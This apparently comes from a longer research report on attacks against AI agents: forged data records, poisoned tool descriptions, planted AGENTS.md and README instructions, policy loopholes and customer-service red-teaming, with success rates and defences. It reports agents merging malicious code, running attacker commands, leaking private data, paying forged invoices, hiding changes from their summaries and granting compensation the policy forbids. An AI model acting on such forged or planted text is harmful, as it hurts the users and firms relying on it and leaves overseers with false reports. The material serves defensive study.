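The first attack concerns how web agents click. The agent's software reduces a page to a numbered list of its visible text and buttons, and keeps a private table that links each number to the real item on the page. To click something, the model returns its number and the software looks it up in the table.

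The attacker posts a product review containing a line that looks like an entry in the list. The line describes a "Read More" button but uses the number of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of the review and returns that number. The software looks up the number in its table, which is correct, and clicks "Buy Now".

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. All three number the items on a page in order, so an attacker can predict which number a button will get. Antigravity also uses screen positions, and the researchers forged those too. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers.

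The researchers used a test site with a one-click purchase button. A purchase from a real shop would presumably also require the user to be logged in with saved payment details. The attack also applies to other services. In cloud storage, for instance, a forged file identifier could make the agent change or share the wrong file.

The second attack begins when a programmer runs into an error that people are discussing on GitHub and asks a coding agent to apply the fix suggested by the project's maintainer, someone responsible for its code. Specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution, since anyone can comment. The tool that fetches the discussion gives each comment's author and role, and the agents generally refused to run a command from an unknown user.

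The attacker therefore posts a comment whose text includes what looks like a second comment, in which a maintainer gives a command as the fix. GitHub correctly records one comment by a stranger, but Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the command to the maintainer and ran it on the programmer's computer. The agents' earlier refusals show that the forged author made the difference.

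This GitHub attack and Manifold Security's test of the code reviewer both involve a false developer, but only in the test was the false name in the Git record itself. A program that read the author field would have found the trusted developer's name in the test and the stranger's name in the GitHub attack.

The third attack forges the agent's history. A contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a written description. The project's developer asks an agent to review the request and merge it if it looks good. Normally the agent reads the description, calls a tool to fetch the changed code, and examines the code before deciding.

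The attacker's description imitates that second step, including a call to the tool and a result showing a harmless change. In the demonstration, the fake result showed a change that made a login page hide the password as the user typed it, while the actual code inserted a script into the page. The model treated the imitation as a record of work already done, concluded that the request looked good and merged it without fetching the code. The same three coding agents were vulnerable.

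A forged tool record gives an attacker more freedom than a forged name or button number, because the attacker can invent any tool call and any result, including the result of a security check. Choi and colleagues point out that a forged record could also make a shopping agent "remember" a price comparison it never made.

By default, the coding agents asked the user for approval before running a command or merging code, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. These requests gave the user little help. Claude in Chrome named the website but not the button it would click. When Claude Code asked to install the malicious package, it described the package as the one the maintainer had suggested, repeating the attacker's false claim. A developer could have discovered this by opening the page on GitHub, but people use agents partly to avoid opening such pages themselves.

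The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the three large companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". According to the article, there was no public report of anyone using agent data injection outside research.

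Anthropic's and Google's later patches for the same coding agents would not stop a model from misreading who wrote a comment. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released mitigations for flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Anthropic's patches addressed prompt injection that led to stolen credentials and malicious code execution, and Google's change addressed a way to bypass Gemini CLI's limits on what it may execute.

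### Success rates without added defences

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases to measure how often models make this mistake. 112 of them used JSON data such as emails, calendar events, stored files and GitHub comments, and 45 used lists of web page elements. The model received the data with a simple question about it, such as who had sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's value.

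| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

All six models were vulnerable. On JSON, they differed little, even between the larger and smaller models in each family. On web pages, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did considerably better than the smaller models in their families, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

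The web figures look more precise than they are. Each is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model may have faced as few as 15 web attacks. In that case, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by only four attacks. Without any attack, the models answered 81.2–84.8% of the JSON questions and 97.8–100.0% of the web questions correctly. All six models came out in 2025, and their makers have released newer ones since.

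A second test had GPT-5.2 use tools to carry out whole tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that includes email, chat, banking and travel planning. The researchers converted the tools' output to JSON and added 108 agent data injection attacks, which they compared with AgentDojo's existing 935 instruction injection attacks. With no defence beyond the model's own training, agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of cases and instruction injection in 0.2%. The same agent completed 86.5% of its ordinary tasks correctly.

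This comparison is uneven because AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so model developers have had time to prepare for attacks like those it contains. The agent data injection attacks were new, and the people who wrote them knew the data format. A fairer comparison might use new instruction injection attacks designed specifically for GPT-5.2. These would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time, but they would have to succeed far more often to close the gap.

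The 49.1% also covers results of differing seriousness. The researchers checked the agent's tool calls and final answers and the state of the simulated workplace, so some successes may have been only a wrong answer. In this test, the forgeries worked on a full agent about as often as on isolated questions, but only nine of the 108 attacks took place in the banking environment, so there is very little evidence about payments.

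### What the attacker needs to know

Choi and colleagues, who assume that the attacker knows the agent's data format, had to learn it themselves for each product.

| Forged item | Affected products | How the researchers learned the format |
|---|---|---|
| Button identifier | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Reverse engineering, or reading the public source code for Nanobrowser |
| Author of a GitHub comment | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Looking at the agent's visible output |
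| Record of a tool call | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Getting the model to reveal it |
| Sender of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | Getting the model to reveal it |
| Author of a message in the chat service Slack | Claude Code | Looking at the agent's visible output |

An attacker can easily learn the format when the agent's software builds it on the user's own computer, because the attacker can install the same product and inspect it. It is harder when the vendor's server builds the format, because the attacker has to jailbreak the model, or talk it into breaking its own rules. Choi told The Hacker News that a jailbreak over several turns of conversation had worked against GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort. He added that a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from a smaller model that is easier to jailbreak.

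A vendor could hide its format more carefully, but Choi expects attackers to keep recovering it because language models cannot reliably avoid revealing it. An attacker who has learned a popular product's format can also use it against every other customer until the vendor changes it, so even a lot of initial effort may be worthwhile.

The tests with curly quotation marks and dollar signs show that an attacker doesn't need to copy the format exactly. Incomplete records succeeded less often, which suggests that mistakes in the layout reduce an attack's success more than these character changes do. The experiments didn't test how well an attacker would do by guessing the whole format, which might be necessary against an unusual, custom-built agent.

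Forgeries also need plausible contents. Some of the details an attacker needs are public, such as the names of a project's maintainers or the positions of the buttons on a shop's website. A company's internal approval rules are usually not public, but an attacker may be able to get them from the agent.

### Forging the supplier's invoice

A fraudster who wants the bookkeeping agent to pay a false invoice could register a domain one letter different from a real supplier's and send the invoice from it. The mail service would accurately record the lookalike address in the sender field. The agent would then compare it with the address in the supplier list. A model might overlook the difference, but a program that compared the addresses character by character would catch it.

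Agent data injection needs no such domain. The fraudster can write from any address and put a fake second email in the body, which gives the supplier's real address as its sender and asks for payment into a new account. The supplier's address may well be on its website. If the model looks up that address in the supplier list, it will find a perfect match. Even an exact comparison works only if the program takes the sender directly from the mail service, because if the model provides the address, it will provide the forged one.

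The fraudster could get around the required phone call to the supplier in the same way as the code review. Along with the invoice and the forged sender, the email would contain a fake search of the agent's notes, with a result saying that a colleague had phoned the supplier on Thursday and the supplier had confirmed the change. If the model accepts the fake search, it has no reason to run a real one, which would find no record of the call.

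For an invoice above €5,000, the fraudster would also need to forge the finance manager's approval. They could do this with another email record that lists the manager's address as the sender. Each additional forgery requires more knowledge of the firm and gives the model another chance to detect the fraud, so it would be easier to keep the invoice below the limit.

Parts of this attack have worked on real products. Choi and colleagues sent ChatGPT and Claude emails that contained a forged second email, and both named the forged sender when the user asked who had written to them. Those demonstrations ended with a wrong answer and did not involve a payment. How often an agent would then transfer money is unknown, and the nine banking attacks in AgentDojo are too few for a good estimate.

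The fraud would also leave evidence. Anyone who opened the accounts mailbox would see one email from an unfamiliar address, with a block of strange text in the body. The agent's log of the tools it had really run would contain no search for the phone call. The owner could find all this in a few minutes, but the agent's report would give them no reason to look. It would describe an ordinary invoice from a known supplier whose new account a colleague had confirmed by phone.

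## Misleading tool descriptions and registry entries

The publisher of a tool can mislead agents without forging anything. The agent's software shows the model the publisher's own description of the tool, and the publisher can lie in it. For example, a registry (a public catalogue of tools) may correctly name the company behind a VAT checker, even though the company's claims about the checker are false. A signed tool definition would prove who wrote those claims, but not that they are true.

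### From description to choice

The model's information about a tool consists of a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, which are the values the agent has to supply, such as a city for a weather service. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToolTweak* that the agent's choice of tool depends almost entirely on this text, which nobody has verified.

Many agents get their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that other people run. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server, the program that offers the tools, registers them by sending their names, descriptions and parameters to the agent's software, which loads the text into the agent's context. The user makes a request only after this, so the publisher's text is in the context from the start, and it stays there even if the agent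 never uses the tool.

Some libraries hold thousands of tools, too many to show the model at once. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, describe the usual two-step solution. A retrieval program scores how similar each tool's text is to the user's request and shortlists the best matches, and the model picks from the shortlist. With q for the request and d for a tool's text:

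shortlist(q) = the k tools with the highest Sim(q, d)

choice = LLM(q, shortlist(q))

A dishonest publisher has to get its tool shortlisted and then chosen by the model. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, a description written only to resemble users' requests got the tool shortlisted every time, but the model chose it in just 5% of cases. A description written only to make the model choose the tool got it shortlisted in 65% of cases and chosen in 63%. When a description combined both kinds of text, the model chose the tool in 99% of cases.

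### Three effects on the agent

Suppose the bookkeeping firm gives its agent a VAT checker from an outside company. That company could misuse the description in three ways:

- **Tool preference.** It calls its product the official checker. The agent picks it over an honest competitor and hands it the suppliers' details.
- **Unrelated call.** It claims that every check requires a search of the finance manager's correspondence. The owner asked only for the invoices to be paid, but the agent searches the correspondence too.
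- **Altered arguments.** It claims that payments to VAT-registered suppliers now go through a clearing account. The agent pays the right invoice with the right bank tool, but enters the wrong account number.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues define the unrelated call and the altered arguments formally, by comparing the call the model makes with the one the user's request needed. They call the unrelated call "explicit invocation hijacking":

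tool called ≠ tool needed

Their name for altered arguments is "implicit parameter manipulation":

tool called = tool needed, but arguments used ≠ arguments needed

In both cases the agent calls a legitimate tool and does not have to run the attacker's tool. The firm's log would show a transfer made with its own bank tool and no call to the VAT checker. Altered arguments are probably harder to notice, because the owner did ask for a transfer.

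The examples in *MINDGUARD* are instruction injection because they put commands in the tool description. The clearing account is a false claim, so it is an attack through content.

### Experiments on tool preference

Attacks on tools, MCP and the agent's actions form the largest class of attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.

Sneh and colleagues measured how much a publisher can gain from a better description. They took ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather and validating email addresses, and offered the model five suitable real tools for each, so an average tool would be chosen for about 20% of requests. An attacking model then rewrote a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using the tool's share of 100 requests as feedback. For comparison, the researchers also tested adding a fixed boast to the end of the original description.

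| Model | Original description | Rewritten over ten rounds | Fixed boast added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |

The boast outperformed the rewriting on five of the six models, even though the rewriting figures use each tool's best round. A publisher therefore needs little skill or effort to benefit. The boast opens with a sentence that describes the tool as the most effective for its purpose and recommends calling it whenever possible. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already tested that sentence alone. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with the sentence more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool.

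In ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacker cannot see the tool library or query the agent, and has to tune the tool's description on a substitute agent. The researchers tested eight models on a library of 199 tools and another of 9,650, with 700 requests for each. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.4% of requests with the small library and 85.1% with the large one. When the description simply ordered the model to choose the tool, the rates were only 4.1% and 27.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rates of such manual attacks to retrieval, since a tool whose description doesn't resemble a request is unlikely to be shortlisted.

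The harm depends on what the preferred tool does. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) built tools that collect personal data. They tested agents in ten simulated settings, including IT operations and portfolio management. The agents held an invented user's details and were told not to disclose them. The malicious tool's description contained no injected instructions, but the tool took those details as parameters. They compared attackers who knew the agent's field and its other tools with attackers who did not.

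| Model | Malicious tool called, attacker knows the field | Malicious tool called, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The scores for leaked data were almost as high as these rates, so an agent that called the tool usually gave it the requested data. When the attacker knew the field, the agents also completed 86–99.7% of their users' tasks, so users would have little reason to suspect anything. Connecting the tools over MCP lowered the rates somewhat, to 81–88% for informed attackers and 20–75% for uninformed ones.

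Mo and colleagues also tried a rule in the system prompt that told the agent to reject suspicious tools. They describe this and another prompt-based defence as nearly useless. That is fair for informed attackers, whose success rate fell by less than seven percentage points on every model, but too harsh for uninformed attackers, whose rate fell by 6 to 22 points. Such a rule is easy to add, but it would be a mistake to rely on it.

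A tool's description can also influence both which tool an agent chooses and what arguments it passes. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, poisoned descriptions made agents call the attacker's tool with a value the attacker chose in 95.3% of cases on average.

### When marketing becomes an attack

The attacker in *ToolTweak* is a legitimate company that wants more customers. It rewrites its tool's description, checks the usage figures and keeps the version that works best. Sneh and colleagues compare this to the A/B testing that companies already do, but consider the result malicious because it disadvantages other providers. The user still gets the weather forecast they asked for, from a tool about as good as its competitors.

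The fixed boast suggests where one might draw a line between puffery and misleading description. Calling a tool "the most effective" is ordinary puffery that nobody can easily check. The statements that the tool has more than 100,000 users and is trusted by OpenAI are factual claims, which the researchers attached to every tool they tested regardless of whether they were true. The advice to call the tool whenever possible is meant to direct the agent rather than describe the tool.

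A practical rule would treat a tool description as an attack if it contains a false claim that could change the agent's decision, or if it directs the agent to do something that using the tool does not require. Banning all instructions from descriptions would not work, because an honest publisher has to explain how to use the tool, for example which date format it accepts. Puffery would not count as an attack under this rule, even when it is very effective. However, an agent that chooses a tool seven times as often because of one boastful sentence has a defect, whether or not anyone exploits it maliciously.

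This rule would miss the tools built by Mo and colleagues. The tools' descriptions attracted agents with words like "comprehensive", which an honest publisher might also use, and the harm came from what the tools did with the data. Anyone deciding whether to install a tool therefore has to check what information it requests and where that information goes.

### MindGuard: tracing what influenced a call

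Defences that check an agent's actions have trouble with poisoned descriptions because the resulting call may look normal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping a trusted planning model away from untrusted data doesn't solve the problem, because the planner has to read the tool descriptions. Their defence, MindGuard, examines the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one.

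In a normal call, attention falls mainly on the user's request and the description of the tool that the agent is calling. In a hijacked call, a lot of it falls on the description of some other tool. MindGuard looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results, and divides the call into the tool's name and its arguments.
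2. It discards "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract a lot of attention without carrying much meaning.
3. It measures the influence of each part of the context on each part of the call by adding up the squared attention weights. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from adding up to a large score.
4. For every tool that the agent is not calling, it calculates

ratio = influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the request + influence of the called tool)

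If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. Unusual influence on the name of the called tool suggests an unrelated call, and unusual influence on the arguments suggests that they have been altered.

The researchers tested MindGuard on five open models, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 98.8%, and when it correctly detected an attack, it identified the tool responsible in 95.5–100% of cases. It added less than a second per call.

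Accuracy overstates how well a detector works here because most calls in some of the tests were normal. For Qwen3-8b without reasoning, the main test contained 68 hijacked calls and 744 normal ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 91.6% accurate. At a strict threshold, MindGuard caught 62 of the 68 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the normal calls. At a looser one, it caught all 68 but flagged 38.9% of the normal calls, which would make the agent irritating to use. When no poisoned description was present, it flagged no calls at the strict threshold and 7.5% at the looser one.

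MindGuard needs access to the model's attention, which a company that rents a closed model from a vendor does not have. The vendor would have to run MindGuard, or the company would have to host an open model itself. Attention also does not strictly reveal cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find text that changes a decision without attracting much attention. They think this would be difficult, but their argument is only heuristic.

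MindGuard also assumes that only the request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. An honest supplier-lookup tool's description might tell the agent to check the currency before making a transfer, and MindGuard could flag that advice as an attack.

The biggest gap is tool preference. MindGuard ignores calls to the poisoned tool itself because its designers assume that ordinary permission systems will stop an untrusted server from doing anything dangerous. But the tools in Mo and colleagues' experiments needed no dangerous permissions, because the agents themselves passed them the data as arguments to a call that looked like part of the task.

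Few other defences have such detailed results. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of those pairings had been directly tested.

### Descriptions that change after approval

Shi and colleagues note that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved the tool, a trick known as a "rug pull". Reading the VAT checker's description before approving it therefore gives an owner little protection. The publisher can keep the description accurate until enough people have installed the tool, then add the false claim about a clearing account.

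Software can detect a changed description without judging whether the new text is true. It only has to store the approved description, compare it with the current one and ask the owner for approval again if they differ. This would also slow down a publisher who tests one version after another, as in *ToolTweak*. But honest publishers update their descriptions too, and an owner who receives approval requests every week may stop reading them.

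### Project files that agents obey

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the folder where they work. Developers use AGENTS.md files to describe a project's conventions and how an agent should handle its code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat such files as trusted context by design. Agents trust them because of their name and location, so anyone who can put a file with the right name in the right folder can give an agent instructions.

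NVIDIA's red team demonstrated this with a malicious software library. When installed in a project, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file that made OpenAI's Codex add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, since a malicious library can already do harm. This objection to the demonstration is reasonable, because the attacker's code was running before the agent read anything.

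Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the security company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's machine. Nobody knew how the file got there, but an attacker needs no code on the victim's computer to plant one, because a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but this protection doesn't cover text files.

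The file looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation. In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. Codex follows the file only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. The attack also changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

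Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which disguised a settings change as a company's internal gateway and sent the user's login token to their server. This attack worked about 50% of the time. The two rates come from different attacks, so they don't directly compare the products. Both rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

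According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever sees the problem as a mismatch between agents that act on text files and security measures built around human approval, rather than a bug in one product. It advises people not to start coding agents in the Downloads folder and to check newly downloaded projects for instruction files.

Human reviewers may not notice malicious instructions in documentation. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave 500 README files a setup step that sent private data to an outside server. Agents followed the step in about 84% of cases when it was worded as a direct command, and less often when it was worded as a suggestion. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the files, and none identified the malicious step. Their most common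 comments were about grammar and wording.

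## Edge cases the rules did not foresee

A manipulator can succeed with entirely accurate documents by finding a situation that the agent's rules handle badly. By contrast, the attacks described so far all put something into the agent's context that a better-informed reader would reject, such as a lie, a forged sender or a stranger's command.

### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is an input that the rule's author did not foresee and that the rule's wording allows or leaves undecided. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has lowered its limit from €5,000 to €1,000, so the agent needs the finance manager's approval for anything larger. A supplier delivers furniture worth €1,900 and sends two invoices for €950 each. The amounts are correct and the sender is genuine. The agent pays both invoices without asking for approval because each is below the limit, so the manager never gets a chance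 to question the purchase.

An unforeseen edge case differs from a software bug, which makes a program fail to do what its author specified. If the agent's software compared invoices with the wrong limit, a programmer could correct the software and leave the rule alone. With the split invoice, the software works and the rule needs to change. An edge case also differs from a false statement, which evidence can expose. If a colleague phoned about the two invoices, the supplier could truthfully confirm both.

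Legitimate exceptions are harder to tell from edge cases. A supplier who fills two unrelated orders in a week may also send two invoices for €950, and the firm would have no objection. A useful test is whether the rule's author, told of the case in advance, would want the rule to apply. The finance manager would want to see a single €1,900 purchase split across two invoices, but probably not two small, unrelated purchases. But the agent has to guess the manager's answer, and the invoices may look the same in both cases.

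An honest supplier can also hit an edge case by accident. An edge case becomes an attack when someone arranges the facts to avoid the rule.

### Rules that conflict or leave a gap

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the written policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. It defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text alone. This is narrower than an edge case. The rule on invoices unambiguously allows two payments of €950, so that case is an edge case but not a loophole under this definition.

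Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline's policy. Some policies don't cover a situation at all, or cover it but omit a boundary case. Others give contradictory guidance, use an undefined term, or leave open whether a customer may take two permitted steps in a row.

The airline, for example, bars changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. A customer with a basic economy ticket could pay to move to a better cabin and then ask for the flight change. A customer who is entitled to cancel could also cancel the ticket and book the flight they wanted. The policy permits cancelling and booking as separate actions, but together they have the same effect as the flight change it appears meant to prevent.

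Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. On the seven airline tasks affected by a loophole, the agents did what the benchmark expected in 37% of runs, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. GPT-5 had the highest score on the other tasks, 64.5%, but scored 32.1% on these seven. It also interpreted the policy inconsistently on a task where the customer might cancel and rebook. In one run it decided that the policy's conditions did not let it cancel the ticket, and in another it applied the same conditions only to refunds.

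The customers in these tasks were not trying to cheat, and a lower score on them means only that the agent and the benchmark's designers read the policy differently. The inconsistency would still help a manipulator, who could start a new conversation after a refusal and hope that the agent reads the policy the other way.

The shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected the results. Once an agent changes an order, the shop's software blocks further changes, so the agent can't act on the doubtful reading. The airline's software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, a limitation stated in its policy. Cao suggests that loopholes become exploitable when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. That fits both cases, but the airline has both a more complex policy and weaker checks, so comparing the two cases does not show how much each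 factor contributes.

### One invoice split into two

The firm's rule looks at one invoice at a time. With x for the amount of an invoice and L for the limit, the agent needs approval when

x > L

If the approval threshold L is €1,000, a single invoice for €1,900 needs approval, but two invoices for €950 each do not. A supplier can collect any total X without approval by dividing it into n invoices, where n is X/L rounded up to a whole number. For €10,000, that takes ten invoices.

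A cumulative limit closes the gap. Let S be the sum that the agent has already paid this supplier without approval in the past 30 days. The agent now needs approval when

S + x > L

For the first invoice, S is zero and the total is €950, so the agent pays. For the second, the total is €950 + €950 = €1,900, so the agent has to ask for approval. Splitting defeats the original rule because it makes each invoice smaller, but it leaves the sum unchanged. The agent will pay at most €1,000 in any 30 days without approval, however many invoices the supplier sends.

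The new rule also has edge cases. A patient supplier can still collect about €1,000 a month, or €12,000 a year. A supplier with two entries in the firm's list gets two allowances. The firm could apply one limit to all its suppliers together, but the agent would then have to ask about most payments. Software should keep the running total, because a model that adds it up from emails may miss one or accept a forged record.

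The limit inconveniences suppliers who send small invoices often. A caterer who bills €300 every week reaches €900 after three invoices, so the fourth needs approval even though nothing unusual has happened. The manager can give the caterer a higher limit, but this also raises the amount someone posing as the caterer could take.

The same weakness exists outside accounting. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) warns, in a theoretical analysis, that a manipulator may get an agent to chain actions that each seem safe but together bypass a safeguard. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks built on this idea. MT-AgentRisk breaks a harmful goal into a series of less suspicious requests, and STAC links plausible tool calls into a chain that does harm only as a whole.

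Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried spreading an improper request over more, shorter messages. With Mistral-Large-3, this did not by itself make the agent fail more often. But the transaction was not split, so the agent still faced the same forbidden action at the end, whereas splitting an invoice removes that action.

### Changing what a word means

A rule can also fail because one of its terms is undefined. One rule requires a colleague to phone the supplier before the bookkeeping agent pays into a new bank account. A supplier could truthfully write that its account is not new because it opened the account in 2015. The developer meant "new to the firm" but never wrote that down, so an agent that accepts the supplier's meaning will pay without the phone call.

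Cao found a similar gap in the airline's policy, which lets customers cancel a "business flight". The policy does not specify whether this includes tickets upgraded to business class after booking. If it does, a customer could pay for an upgrade to qualify for a cancellation. Cao lists this loophole as untested.

Freysa, a contest that opened on 22 November 2024, shows a cruder form of redefinition. People paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a pool of cryptocurrency, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the pool would win. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* (2024), 195 participants sent 482 messages, and the price of a message rose to $444.36 by the end. Willison valued the prize at around $45,000, and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) at about $47,000.

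Willison searched the site's source code and found a log of what he believes was the winning conversation. In a message that imitated the start of a new session, the player told the agent to answer only with a tool call and falsely claimed that the tool for approving transfers was meant for incoming money. The player then offered to contribute $100. The agent approved the contribution, but the tool paid money out and sent the player the entire balance, as The Decoder reported.

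The winner persuaded the agent to accept a false account of which action released the money. The agent could go on believing that it must not release the money, so the winner did not have to argue for breaking the rule. Freysa is not a pure edge case, because the message contained a lie about the tool and orders disguised as system text, whereas the supplier with the account from 2015 needs neither. In both attacks, however, the rule's wording stays intact while the agent stops applying it to the case at hand.

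The contest is weak evidence about current models. Its players could also read the agent's prompt and code, which outsiders usually can't. But it shows why a rule about payments should refer to something that software can measure. The balance was leaving the pool regardless of what anyone called the tool, and a program could have checked the direction of the transfer without relying on how the model interpreted it.

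### Facts that change after the check

An agent may check a fact correctly but act on it after it has stopped being true. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays some suppliers through their websites. It reads a price of €950, confirms that this is below the limit and clicks the payment button, but in the meantime the supplier has raised the price to €1,400. The page was accurate both times and the agent made the required check, but the rule's author had assumed that the price would stay the same. An attacker can exploit the same assumption by changing a tool description after the owner has approved it.

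*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen to browser agents. The layout may change, so a click lands on a different button. A value may change while the page looks the same, which can put a purchase over the user's budget. Or an action may be valid only briefly, as with a one-time code that expires before the agent enters it.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. It examined the correct sequence of tool calls for 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two calls. In 56 of the tasks, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. Almost any agent that reads data before acting on it will have such a gap, and the study did not measure how often an attacker could exploit one.

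They also tested three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans with a gap. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** A program watched for pairs of tool calls that a model had labelled as risky. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
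- **Merging the calls.** The researchers combined risky pairs into single tools, so that the model no longer stopped to think between the check and the action. In the simulated Slack workspace, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of the agent's runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Over 66 tasks that is a difference of about three runs, so it may be partly due to chance. The reduction in the time gap is much more convincing, but it helps only where the model's thinking causes the delay. If the finance manager approves an invoice on Friday and the agent pays it on Monday, merging two tool calls does not help. The agent's software would have to read the amount and the account number again just before paying and compare them with what the manager approved.

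*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers devoted to the problem: Lilienthal and Hong's and a follow-up on browser agents. The follow-up found exploitable gaps across ten open-source agents and on many real websites.

### Customer-service agents and dishonest customers

Most experiments with hostile customers test whether an agent will follow its policy, usually when the customer wants something the policy forbids. These aren't pure edge cases, but the results are still relevant because an agent that gives way on a clear rule is unlikely to do better with an unclear one.

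*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Cao examined. A malicious customer tried to obtain compensation or upgrades they were not entitled to. The attack succeeded in 29.3% of cases against GPT-4o and 2.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It succeeded in 11.0% of cases against the smaller GPT-4o mini, but that model also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o, so some attacks may have failed because it could not do what the attacker asked.

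In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) selected 20 airline tasks in which the customer's request broke the policy and built an attacking system called CRAFT. One part of CRAFT analyzes the policy, another invents a false premise that would make the request acceptable, a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning, and a fourth talks to the agent. To cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify, for example, the customer might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning a change of plans.

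With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, an ordinary customer who simply asked for something forbidden succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, while CRAFT succeeded in 70.0%. Over four attempts at the same task, the chance of succeeding at least once was 60% for the ordinary customer and 85% for CRAFT.

The researchers then removed parts of CRAFT to see which ones mattered. Without the false premises, success fell from 70.0% to 46.6%, barely better than simply asking. It fell to 55.0% without the part that studied the policy, and to 67.5% without the advice on what to leave out. CRAFT therefore depended mainly on the false premises, and an agent could have caught the one about insurance by checking the booking record.

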